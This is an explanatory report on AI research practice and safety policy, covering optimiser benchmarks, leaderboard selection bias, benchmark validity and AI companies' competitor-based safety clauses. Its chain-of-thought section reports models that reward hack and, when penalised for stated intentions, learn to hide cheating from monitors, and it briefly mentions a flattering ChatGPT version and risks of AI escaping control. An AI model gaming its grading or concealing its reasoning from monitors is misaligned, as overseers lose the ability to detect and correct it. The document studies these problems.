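Here m is a running average of recent gradients, which show how the error changes as w changes, and v is a running average of their squares. Dividing by √v stops parameters with large gradients from moving much further than the rest, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The developer chooses the learning rate, η, which controls the size of each step, and the weight decay, λ, which pulls parameters towards zero.

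Researchers have proposed many replacements for AdamW. Wen and colleagues list ten, and the papers introducing eight of them claimed to train models twice as fast as AdamW. But when Wen and colleagues published their study in September 2025, they knew of only one notable developer that had switched. Either developers were passing up much faster training out of habit, or the claims were wrong.

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternative optimisers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. For models of up to about 500 million parameters, they tuned every optimiser separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped. They chose settings for the largest models by extrapolating from those results.

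Most of the claimed speedup disappeared. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. Several earlier papers had used AdamW with settings from GPT-3. For a model with 100 million parameters, a better learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimiser could therefore seem to double training speed just because its inventors had tuned it more carefully than AdamW.

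Giving two optimisers the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair, because their best settings can differ. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion but about 0.1 for AdamW. Comparing optimisers partway through training can also be misleading, because the one that is behind may still finish ahead.

The fastest optimisers in the retest, including Muon, adjust whole grids of parameters together. This takes extra computation at each step, though good programming can keep the increase below 10%. Wen and colleagues mainly measured speed by how much text it took to train a model to a given accuracy, which leaves out the extra computation. If Muon cuts the text required by a factor of 1.1 but each step takes nearly 10% more computation, it saves almost nothing. If the extra computation is negligible, Muon saves about 9%, or $9 million on a $100 million training run.

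Muon has nonetheless begun to spread. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a variant of Muon. Zhipu AI, also Chinese, used Muon for its GLM-4.5 model, released the same month. A company is unlikely to risk such an expensive training run on a method it hasn't tried, so these choices are decent evidence that Muon works in models far larger than those in the retest. They are weaker evidence of how much faster it is, since measuring that would require training Kimi K2 again with AdamW.

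Later research has also questioned whether Muon's advantage shrinks in larger models. In December 2025, Shikai Qiu and colleagues reported that Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly vanished unless they adjusted the learning rate and weight decay correctly as the models grew. The earlier retest may therefore have had a milder version of the flaw it exposed, because its settings for the largest models were extrapolated.

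Optimiser rankings also depend on other details of the experiment. A study by Semenov and colleagues, which appeared around the same time as the retest, ranked two other optimisers above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this largely to the smaller batches of text in that study's most thorough experiments. In their own tests, Muon was best with moderate amounts of text but fell behind two rivals at eight times the Chinchilla amount.

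On this evidence, developers were right to doubt that they could double their training speed by replacing AdamW. But AdamW's popularity is no longer a good reason to assume it is the best choice for a large model. Leading American companies generally don't disclose which optimiser they use, so it is hard to tell how standard AdamW still is.

### Leaving a model's written reasoning alone

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor it, usually with another model, for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task properly. Leading developers now try not to penalise a model during training for writing that it plans to cheat, because it may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

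In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers had an older model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning of a more advanced model in training. GPT-4o was very effective at spotting reward hacking. When the researchers penalised the reasoning it flagged, the advanced model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

The rule became popular quickly. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) recall that a couple of years earlier, the prevailing opinion was that written reasoning was useless for monitoring because it often misrepresented how a model reached its answer. Their safety team at Google DeepMind argued that this happens mostly on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need the reasoning. On a hard task, the model has to write down the steps to get the answer, so the text should be informative. Shah and Farquhar now see a "tentative industry consensus" that written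 reasoning is important, and give their own team much of the credit. They have an interest in that account, but others can test their argument's prediction.

Google has since estimated what happens when a developer breaks the rule, by analysing an existing small training run that had put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). By the end of the run, terms associated with reward hacking were 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the model's solutions that tend to accompany reward hacking were 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

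That last figure is a share of the hacks, so it understates the problem if the model was also hacking more often. Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features that accompany them. For every 100 hacks at the start, the totals would then be:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks the model didn't mention | 11 | 46 |
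| Total | 100 | 126 |

Unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled, while mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%. Hacking terms fell much more, which suggests that the model also became less explicit about the hacks it still mentioned. Anyone who judged the training by those terms alone would have thought it was working well.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the training process could no longer see the reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in the first run. The pressure may not have caused the 26% rise, since models sometimes learn to hack more during training anyway. The first run was also small and not part of any model Google released, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models. Still, the result is what the rule's supporters predicted.

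Developers who agree with the rule can still break it by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the safety research organisation Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of its Claude Mythos Preview model to this kind of pressure in about 8% of training episodes. It was at least the second such accident at the company. Redwood thinks this significantly weakens the case for trusting the model's reasoning.

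Google's policy is to avoid training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that training directly on a model's reasoning risks destroying its usefulness. He doesn't think approaches like Google's have weakened monitoring much so far. But he thinks monitoring is getting harder for other reasons, possibly including indirect pressure on the reasoning, so a developer could follow the policy and still lose some of its ability to monitor.

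Google could detect the hacks the model didn't mention because it had a measure that didn't depend on what the model wrote about itself, namely the features of the solutions. Many tests of AI models have no such independent measure.

### Twenty-seven private tries on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, which an organisation called LMArena runs, became the best-known public ranking of AI models after its launch in 2023. A visitor types in a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The votes give each model a score on a scale like the one for chess players. If two models have scores A and B, the first should win a share of votes equal to

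1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points means winning about 53%. Small differences can matter commercially, because developers advertise their place in the ranking and leading models often have similar scores.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some large companies privately tested many versions of a model before choosing one to release. Meta tested 27 in a single month before it launched Llama 4. Companies could withhold disappointing scores, so the public saw only the score of the version they chose.

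The best of many scores is usually too high, even if nobody cheats. Each score reflects a model's real quality plus some luck in who voted and what they asked. If a company picks the highest, it tends to pick a version that was lucky. Suppose all the versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, meaning that luck typically moves it by about that much. If the luck follows a bell curve, the winner will on average look better than it is by:

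| Versions tested | Average overstatement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 8 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

If each score has a standard error of 10 points, testing 27 versions also gives a 46% chance that at least one score will be 20 or more points too high. That standard error is realistic for a new model. LMArena requires at least 1,000 votes before it treats a score as stable, and that many votes give a standard error of roughly 11 points for a model that wins about half its contests.

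If the versions differ in quality, the highest scorer will often be a better model as well as a lucky one, so the company benefits from choosing it. Meta's case suggests that a company may also choose a version that suits the Arena and release a different one. The version of Llama 4 that reached second place was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation. When LMArena later tested the publicly downloadable version, it came 32nd.

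Singh and colleagues raised other concerns about fairness. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Developers could use this data to train models to do well on the Arena. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also found that LMArena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

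Several members of the team worked for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that visitors rarely saw Cohere's model. They disclosed this in the paper. Their affiliation is some reason for caution about which complaints they chose to raise, but it doesn't affect whether their arithmetic is correct.

### How much LMArena's reply answers

LMArena defended itself partly by arguing that its rules were public and applied to everyone. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that LMArena had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024. Any provider could submit as many versions as it liked, if LMArena had capacity.

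This is a good answer to the charge that private testing was secret, but a weaker one to the charge that LMArena hadn't told everyone about testing many versions at once, since the same reply promised to "explicitly state" in a future policy that providers may do this. A small company that had read the existing policy might not have realised how many versions its rivals were testing. LMArena also noted that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But Cohere submitted at least some of those for the study, to measure the advantage of private testing, and according to Singh and colleagues it had done no private testing before.

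Even if every company had known the rules and used them equally, the scores could still have misled readers. Fairness matters to the companies, but someone choosing a model needs to know whether the score is accurate. She can't correct for luck unless she knows how many versions the company tried.

LMArena also argued that the effect on scores was small and temporary. It estimated that a company that tested 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in. The argument about new votes is correct. If 1,200 votes from private testing make a model look 20 points too good, another 10,800 public votes will reduce the error to about 2 points.

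LMArena used to publish a model's score once it had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing. A score on launch day, when journalists and customers pay most attention, could therefore rest entirely on the votes the company had used to choose that version. If a company tested 27 equally good versions with 2,000 votes each and picked the top scorer, that version's score would be about 16 points too high.

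LMArena was right on some technical points. In the paper's simulation, private testing raised scores by more than 100 points, but the size of the effect depended on an assumption about how much scores vary, which did not come from Arena data. The experiment in which a model's win rate doubled used a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so it doesn't show that Arena data would have the same effect on human votes.

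Another of LMArena's corrections partly supports its critics. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice and received scores of 1069 and 1054. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap could easily be chance. But this also means a company could have gained 15 points by submitting one model twice and hiding the lower score.

The two sides also quoted different figures for open models, 8.8% and 40.9%. Most of the gap seems to come from how they defined "open". The lower figure covers only models whose developers release everything needed to rebuild them, while the higher one also includes the many others that people can download and run.

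LMArena has since changed some of its practices. Under a policy published in September (LMArena, 2025), it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. It also promises to publish a list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked. Companies can still test several versions and see the results privately. LMArena has not adopted the limit of perhaps three versions at a time that Singh and colleagues suggested, and it does not require companies to publish every score. Readers who wait for the preliminary label to disappear can avoid most of the problem of luck, but they still can't see how hard a company worked to suit the Arena's voters, whose tastes may differ from theirs.

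### What benchmark scores leave out

Other standard ways of measuring AI models besides Chatbot Arena also have weaknesses. In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues published a review of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, assessed with the help of 29 experts. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Leaving these out can easily lead to false conclusions. On a benchmark with 100 questions, a model that scores 80% has a standard error of 4 points, so a rival's score of 83% is weak evidence that the rival is better.

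The review also examined whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest. Many aimed to measure something broad, such as reasoning, without a definition that most researchers would accept. About a quarter used questions partly because they were easy to obtain. Questions reused from a mathematics exam that bans calculators, for instance, usually involve convenient numbers, so a model might do well on them and still make mistakes with larger ones.

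The reviewers looked only at published papers from leading conferences, so they probably saw better benchmarks than average. Their findings mean that a developer can't defend a benchmark just by saying that everyone reports it. Most benchmark scores aren't necessarily wrong, though, because a vaguely defined test can still rank models correctly.

Researchers also commonly score a model on one attempt at each question. That score doesn't measure consistency, because a model can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time.

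Suppose a model averages 97% accuracy when it tries each question once. It might always fail the same 3% of questions and always get the rest right. Or it might always get 85% of the questions right and answer the other 15% correctly only 80% of the time. A user can't easily avoid the questions in that 15%, because the model usually answers them correctly.

The score that matters depends on how people will use the model. For someone who asks a question once and checks the answer, the single-try score is a fair guide. A company that lets a model handle thousands of similar requests unsupervised should care more about the share of questions the model gets right every time, or how often its errors would do harm.

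Researchers can check a test by seeing whether its scores predict something people care about independently, such as whether a programmer finishes her work sooner with the higher-scoring model. This takes more work than checking a training method, and someone still has to decide which outcome to measure. The Arena's voters choose the answers they like, which has some value, but a model can also earn votes by flattering them. Training partly on users' approval contributed to an overly flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

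### Why so few people run retests

The papers that claimed to beat AdamW stood for years partly because researchers gain little by correcting each other. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving Sophia, one of the optimisers those papers proposed. Keller Jordan, who later led the development of Muon, found that Sophia's inventors had compared it with a badly tuned version of AdamW. He said publicly that the research community wouldn't value a paper about this, so he described the problem only on Twitter. To their credit, three of Sophia's inventors later helped run Wen's retest, but a field can't rely on researchers volunteering to correct their own work.

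Even when a researcher publishes a correction, few people may read it. Schaeffer and colleagues mention one critique, in a respected but small journal, that has received 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. In another case, nearly 14,000 papers have cited a method for representing documents as numbers, although one of its two inventors has said that the other's results could not be reproduced. Readers have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

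The conferences where most AI research appears make this worse. Unlike many journals, they generally have no procedure for attaching a correction to a paper or forcing its withdrawal. Reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks to look for mistakes. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, about ten times as many as a decade earlier, while the number of qualified reviewers has grown much more slowly. As in Smaldino and McElreath's model of bad science, careers depend mainly on producing new results.

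Schaeffer and colleagues propose that these conferences create a separate track for refutations and critiques. Reviewers would judge a submission by the strength of its evidence and the influence of the work it criticised. The conference would link it to the original paper, and the original authors could respond. NeurIPS created a similar track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021, after deciding that researchers had too little incentive to work on them.

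Good critiques can appear in the main part of a conference, and some have won awards. One was a 2021 paper by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues that questioned years of reported progress in reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. But by then the field had spent up to six years building on those results. It is also hard to tell from a few prominent successes how many critiques reviewers rejected or researchers never wrote.

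A more serious worry is that the track would encourage petty or hostile papers, perhaps from rivals. Schaeffer and colleagues would require critiques to address a paper's central claims, and reviewers could enforce that fairly well. It would be harder to stop critics from targeting people they disliked, or famous papers in order to get the most attention. Targeting famous papers might not be so bad, since their mistakes mislead the most people.

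Refutations can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a case in which critics of a method for making image classifiers harder to fool later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. The optimiser research suggests that this will happen regularly, because a retest involves as many choices as the original experiment. That is more a reason to publish the details of retests and repeat the important ones, as researchers did with Chinchilla, than to leave the original claims unchecked.

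A new track would help less with the cost of retests. Wen and colleagues used 128 of Google's specialised chips to study models with at most 1.2 billion parameters, and Kimi K2 has about 800 times as many. A fair comparison requires training two models, and few universities could afford to train even one of that size. The companies that could afford it have little reason to publish a result that would help their competitors, and outsiders can't retest a method that a company has never described.

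## Competitors' conduct as a reason for weaker safety measures

A developer can admit that a practice is risky and still defend it by pointing to its competitors. It may argue that if they will do the same thing anyway, holding back alone would put it at a serious disadvantage and protect nobody. Several leading AI companies have written versions of this argument into their safety frameworks. Business ethicists debated it decades earlier, often about cases such as bribery, and their work helps show what the companies would have to prove.

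### When "everyone's doing it" can justify an act

Ronald Green, an ethicist at Dartmouth College, first published *When is "Everyone's Doing It" A Moral Justification?* in 1991. He was asking for more than an excuse, which in his terms means withholding blame that someone deserves. Green proposed five conditions for deciding when other people's behaviour justifies joining in something otherwise undesirable. In outline, they are:

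1. Refraining would unavoidably do significant harm to the person who refrains, or to people she is responsible for.
2. Joining in would not itself do serious harm to others.
3. Joining in would not encourage others to behave harmfully.
4. Refraining would not lead others to refrain.
5. Refraining would unavoidably cause other people at least as much harm as joining in.

Suppose every furniture shop in a town inflates its list prices so that it can advertise large discounts. A shop that refused might lose its customers, and the other shops would probably carry on anyway. Shoppers who know about the practice aren't hurt much by one more inflated price. Under Green's first four conditions, that shop has a fairly good case for doing the same. A haulage company that overloads its lorries because its rivals do has a much worse case, since its own lorries can kill people whatever the rivals do.

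A company can't appeal to a hardship that it could reasonably have escaped another way. Green counts a hardship as unavoidable if, for example, every way of escaping it would lead to something worse, such as closing the business.

The third and fourth conditions set Green apart from people who consider only an act's direct effects. The philosopher Kurt Baier had argued that the only reason to hold back is to avert bad consequences, so nobody has to hold back if others will cause them anyway. Green thought this ignored what would happen if the conduct became public and people treated it as a rule. He discussed a thought experiment in which a murderer offers to spare twenty people if someone else kills one. The killing is the better choice if only those lives count, but Green pointed out that giving in would invite others to make people commit violence for them in the same way.

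Kavka similarly argued in *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right* that a company may sometimes break a moral rule that its rivals are breaking, to avoid an unfair disadvantage, but only under quite restricted conditions. The idea goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who thought that a person need not follow rules that everyone else breaks if following them would ruin him, but must follow them once he has enough assurance that the others will too.

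Richard De George, another business ethicist, objected in *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991) that people don't usually accept "everybody's doing it" as a justification for an otherwise immoral act. Children try it on their parents without success, and business people try it when they pay bribes in countries where bribery is common. Green replied in *Everyone's Doing It* (1991).

The strength of this defence depends largely on whether other people's conduct changes the effect of the act. A bribe corrupts an official however many other companies pay bribes. But if a fishing fleet is certain to exhaust a stock of fish, one captain who stays in port may save no fish. AI companies that use this defence assume that weakening safeguards is more like fishing than bribery, since one company's restraint may prevent little harm if its competitors carry on.

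### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Companies usually put the argument in terms of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds over a stated baseline. Marginal risk is easier to estimate than absolute (total) risk, because catastrophes are rare and nobody has good data on them. It also measures how much difference a developer's own model makes. But the estimate can change completely depending on the baseline.

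*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes several baselines a developer could compare its model with: human performance, the technology available in an earlier year such as 2023, its own previous model, or a competitor's model.

Suppose companies A and B have equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and the yearly chance of a major biological attack depends on which models are available:

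| Models available | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0% |
| Only A's | 1.5% |
| Only B's | 1.5% |
| Both | 1.6% |

In a hypothetical case, company A's model adds 0.5 percentage points of risk compared with a world without AI, but only 0.1 compared with a world that already has company B's model. Company B can say the same about A. Each can truthfully report that it adds 0.1 points to the risk its rival has already created, although together they have added 0.6. When two companies' models can substitute for each other, most of the risk may appear in neither company's account.

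*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent in the kind of baseline they use. A reader who learns that a model adds little risk may therefore not know what the developer compared it with.

Few other industries let a company use its competitor as the baseline. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They mention a partial precedent in biology, where another laboratory may add relatively little risk by working with a virus that several others already handle, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

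### What the companies' policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of the frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table shows how three companies' policies changed:

| Date | Policy | Position on competitors |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, but only after consulting governments |
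| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Might adopt its own protocols only if other developers adopted similar ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards |
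| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Removed the February line, but might adjust its security if public models with similar capabilities had weaker security |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Dropped its commitment to pause, and turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Kept that structure, with three commitments that depend on competitors |

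The OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies in the table were the latest as of October 2025. Before using its provision, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that a rival had released such a system, and judge that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

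Google DeepMind's deletion was a smaller change than it might seem, because in the September version the company still described some safeguards as having much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

Meta's February 2025 framework went further by treating a model as reaching its "critical" threshold only if a specified catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this test could leave two equally dangerous models below the threshold, because an attacker who lost access to one could use the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test.

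### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. But in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point to an "escape clause" in a footnote that would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards.

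Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will keep at least its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. But security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it alone.

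Williams and Freund observe that this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals fell short. It now starts from weaker ones and commits to stronger ones only if rivals adopt them or it has a clear lead. This matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, since that uncertainty used to be a reason to keep the strong safeguards and now leaves Anthropic free to do without them.

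Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains the three commitments related to competitors:

- **A clear lead.** If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
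- **Careful competitors.** If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument, Anthropic will at least match their overall reduction of risk. It will delay if it has to.
- **A better safeguard elsewhere.** If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

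The first two commitments apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled or is about to, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

The two commitments also don't cover the situation Anthropic says it is worried about. If several companies are close together and one of them is careless, Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful, so neither commitment would require a delay. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but this is a statement of intent and doesn't bind it.

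The second commitment resembles Hobbes's rule, since Anthropic has to comply once it is assured that the others will. But Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these scenarios applies, and the commitment has little effect if the assurance never comes.

Anthropic has also made it harder for itself to rely on marginal risk without saying so. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Under this rule, company A in the earlier example could not report only the 0.1 points it adds. If Anthropic judges that the industry's risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with competitors, it must publish the comparison, explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the report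 must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

### The case against holding back alone

The simplest version of the companies' case concerns misuse. If a terrorist can get help from a rival's model, a developer's refusal may only send him there. The safeguards still cost the developer money and annoy legitimate customers, and the developer could perhaps spend that money on research that makes a bigger difference.

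Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research and to influence the others.

A numerical example shows how this could be right. Suppose that all the danger comes from whichever developer is ahead when AI reaches some critical level. A careless developer in that position would cause a catastrophe with probability 15%. A careful one, which has had to give up some safeguards to keep pace, would do so with probability 8%. If each has an even chance of being ahead, the overall risk is 11.5%. If the careful developer pauses, the careless one will certainly be ahead and the overall risk rises to 15%.

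This is a serious argument, and it would hold even if the careful developer cared nothing about profit. But it supports staying in the race, and doesn't by itself justify leaving out any particular safeguard. If the careful developer could reduce its own risk from 8% to 3% without falling behind, the overall risk would be 9%. A company that relies on this argument therefore has to show that the safeguards it leaves out would have made it lose the lead.

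### Rivals' safeguards and the number of users

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish the facts this argument depends on. A company that wants to lower its safeguards has to know that a rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own won't meaningfully increase the total risk.

Companies struggle to judge even their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Judging a rival's model is harder, because a company may have to rely on published test results, which may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods. Rivals also keep some safeguards secret, and a model's behaviour doesn't reveal everything its developer did before release. A company under commercial pressure may well choose whichever interpretation saves it money.

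Better information wouldn't settle the matter, because weakening safety measures leaves the total risk unchanged only under certain conditions. A would-be attacker must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, since models have different strengths. An attacker might also choose a famous model because he has never heard of a more dangerous one, in which case a company that weakens the famous model's safeguards gives him help he didn't already have.

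Some harms also grow with the number of people using a model. Suppose a careless company's chatbot has 50 million users and gives dangerous medical advice that injures two in every million. A more careful company's chatbot has 200 million users and injures one in every million. Together they injure 300 people. If the careful company lowers its safeguards to its rival's level, its chatbot injures 400 people instead of 200, and the total rises to 500, even though its chatbot is no worse than one already on the market.

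Risks from AI systems that escape their developers' control may add up in a similar way. Williams and colleagues note that if one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, two could double the probability. The earlier example assumed that only the leading developer could cause a catastrophe. If both developers could do so independently, with probabilities of 8% and 15%, the overall risk would be about 22%. If the more careful developer paused, the risk would fall to 15%, which reverses the earlier conclusion.

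The careful developer could still help by making its rival safer, for instance by publishing safety research. To offset its own 8% risk, it would have to cut the careless developer's risk from 15% to about 7.6%. So the argument against a pause depends heavily on where the danger comes from. If every developer of powerful AI adds to the danger, a company that argues against pausing has to believe that its presence makes its rivals much safer.

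### How small increases accumulate

Standards can fall suddenly if one company abandons a safeguard and its rivals' policies let them follow. The least responsible company has then in effect set the standard for all of them.

They can also fall gradually, with no single decision looking reckless. Suppose companies release ten models in succession, and each developer accepts a model 5% riskier than the last one on the market. The risk after ten releases is

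1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times what it was at the start, an increase of 63%. After twenty releases it would be up by 165%. Every developer could say truthfully that it had raised the risk by only 5%. The engineers who accepted a little more damage to the space shuttle's O-rings after each flight went wrong in much the same way, but here the steps could be spread over several companies, so that no one company need ever have accepted a large increase.

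A fixed baseline would expose the problem early. If developers compared each model with the one on the market before the ten releases began, they would already see an increase of about 10% at the second release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

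OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival helps to some extent. If every company that responded to a careless rival kept that promise, none would fall to the rival's level. But a company that underestimates a rival's hidden safeguards can drop below the rival by mistake and give others a reason to weaken their own safeguards. The promise also lets a company weaken its safeguards a lot in a single step if the rival is very careless.

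### GovAI's mixed verdict on version 3.0

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's February 2026 policy at first, mainly because without the pause commitment the company seemed more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it.

They compared dropping the commitment with two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, but it would have fallen behind. Or it could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They thought it better to drop the commitment openly than to leave in place a promise that Anthropic wouldn't follow. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a danger threshold, because the admission would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

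They were also encouraged that Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. The company did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Williams and Freund still have substantial doubts, though. Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and its risk reports require outside review only in narrow circumstances. A pause would have shown the public that Anthropic took the danger seriously, while a report that admits high risk but defends a release is unlikely to do so. They also think that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation, and that Anthropic's efforts fall short of what its own argument requires.

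Some people lost trust in Anthropic over the change because it had let them believe the pause commitment was binding. Williams and Freund understand the complaint but largely accept Anthropic's reasons. Their verdict seems fair on honesty, but it is less reassuring about safety, because a candid policy can still permit a dangerous release.

### Whether a race to the top works

If companies copy each other's bad practices, they might also copy good ones. Anthropic has long promoted this idea as a "race to the top", in which a developer shows that a safety measure is practical and its competitors feel pressure to adopt it. The July 2026 commitment to match a better safeguard is a small example. Williams and Freund encourage other companies to make the same commitment.

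Safety frameworks are the best evidence that one developer's safety measures can lead competitors to adopt similar ones. Eleven other companies had followed Anthropic's example by early 2026. But Meta took 17 months, and many developers had promised governments a framework at the Seoul summit, so competition doesn't explain all of the adoption. A framework also burdens a developer much less than a long delay.

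Imitation can spread exemptions as well. Anthropic broadened its clause about competitors in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI added theirs within about six months. The timing doesn't prove they copied Anthropic, since they faced the same competition and could have reached the same idea independently. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adding anything like its risk reports.

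A race to the top probably works best for problems that customers notice. If a model invents facts or deletes files, its users complain, and a developer that fixes the problem can win them over. A safeguard against biological weapons mostly protects people who aren't customers, and few users would change companies to get it. Even a successful race leaves out any developer that doesn't compete on safety, and for some dangers one such developer is enough to cause the harm.

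### Anthropic's position under Green's conditions

Anthropic's policy leaves open the option of developing and releasing highly capable models without the safeguards it recommends for everyone, because competitors lack them. Green's conditions can be applied to this option only as a plan, since Anthropic said in July 2026 that the situation it fears had not yet arisen. The plan meets the first and fifth conditions best and the third and fourth worst.

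**Unavoidable harm to itself.** Anthropic could lose its place among the leading developers if it paused for a long time, which would significantly harm the company and its staff. A delay of a few weeks to finish one safeguard probably wouldn't have that effect. Some safeguards may pay for themselves, since a reputation for safety can attract customers and employees. Anthropic therefore meets this condition for the measures that would harm it most, and would have to argue the case for each of the others.

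To rely on competitors' conduct, Anthropic would have to show that its own model adds no serious harm. For misuse, it could sometimes do this by showing that attackers already had an equally useful model and would easily switch to it. This would be much harder to show for the risk of losing control of AI, because each model with inadequate safeguards may be a separate source of danger. The possible harm is also catastrophic, so even a small added probability could count as serious.

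Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so its example is among the most influential. If it released a highly capable model without the safeguards it recommends, competitors could cite that decision to justify doing the same. Anthropic has promised to explain any such decision publicly, which might limit the damage if competitors also explained theirs.

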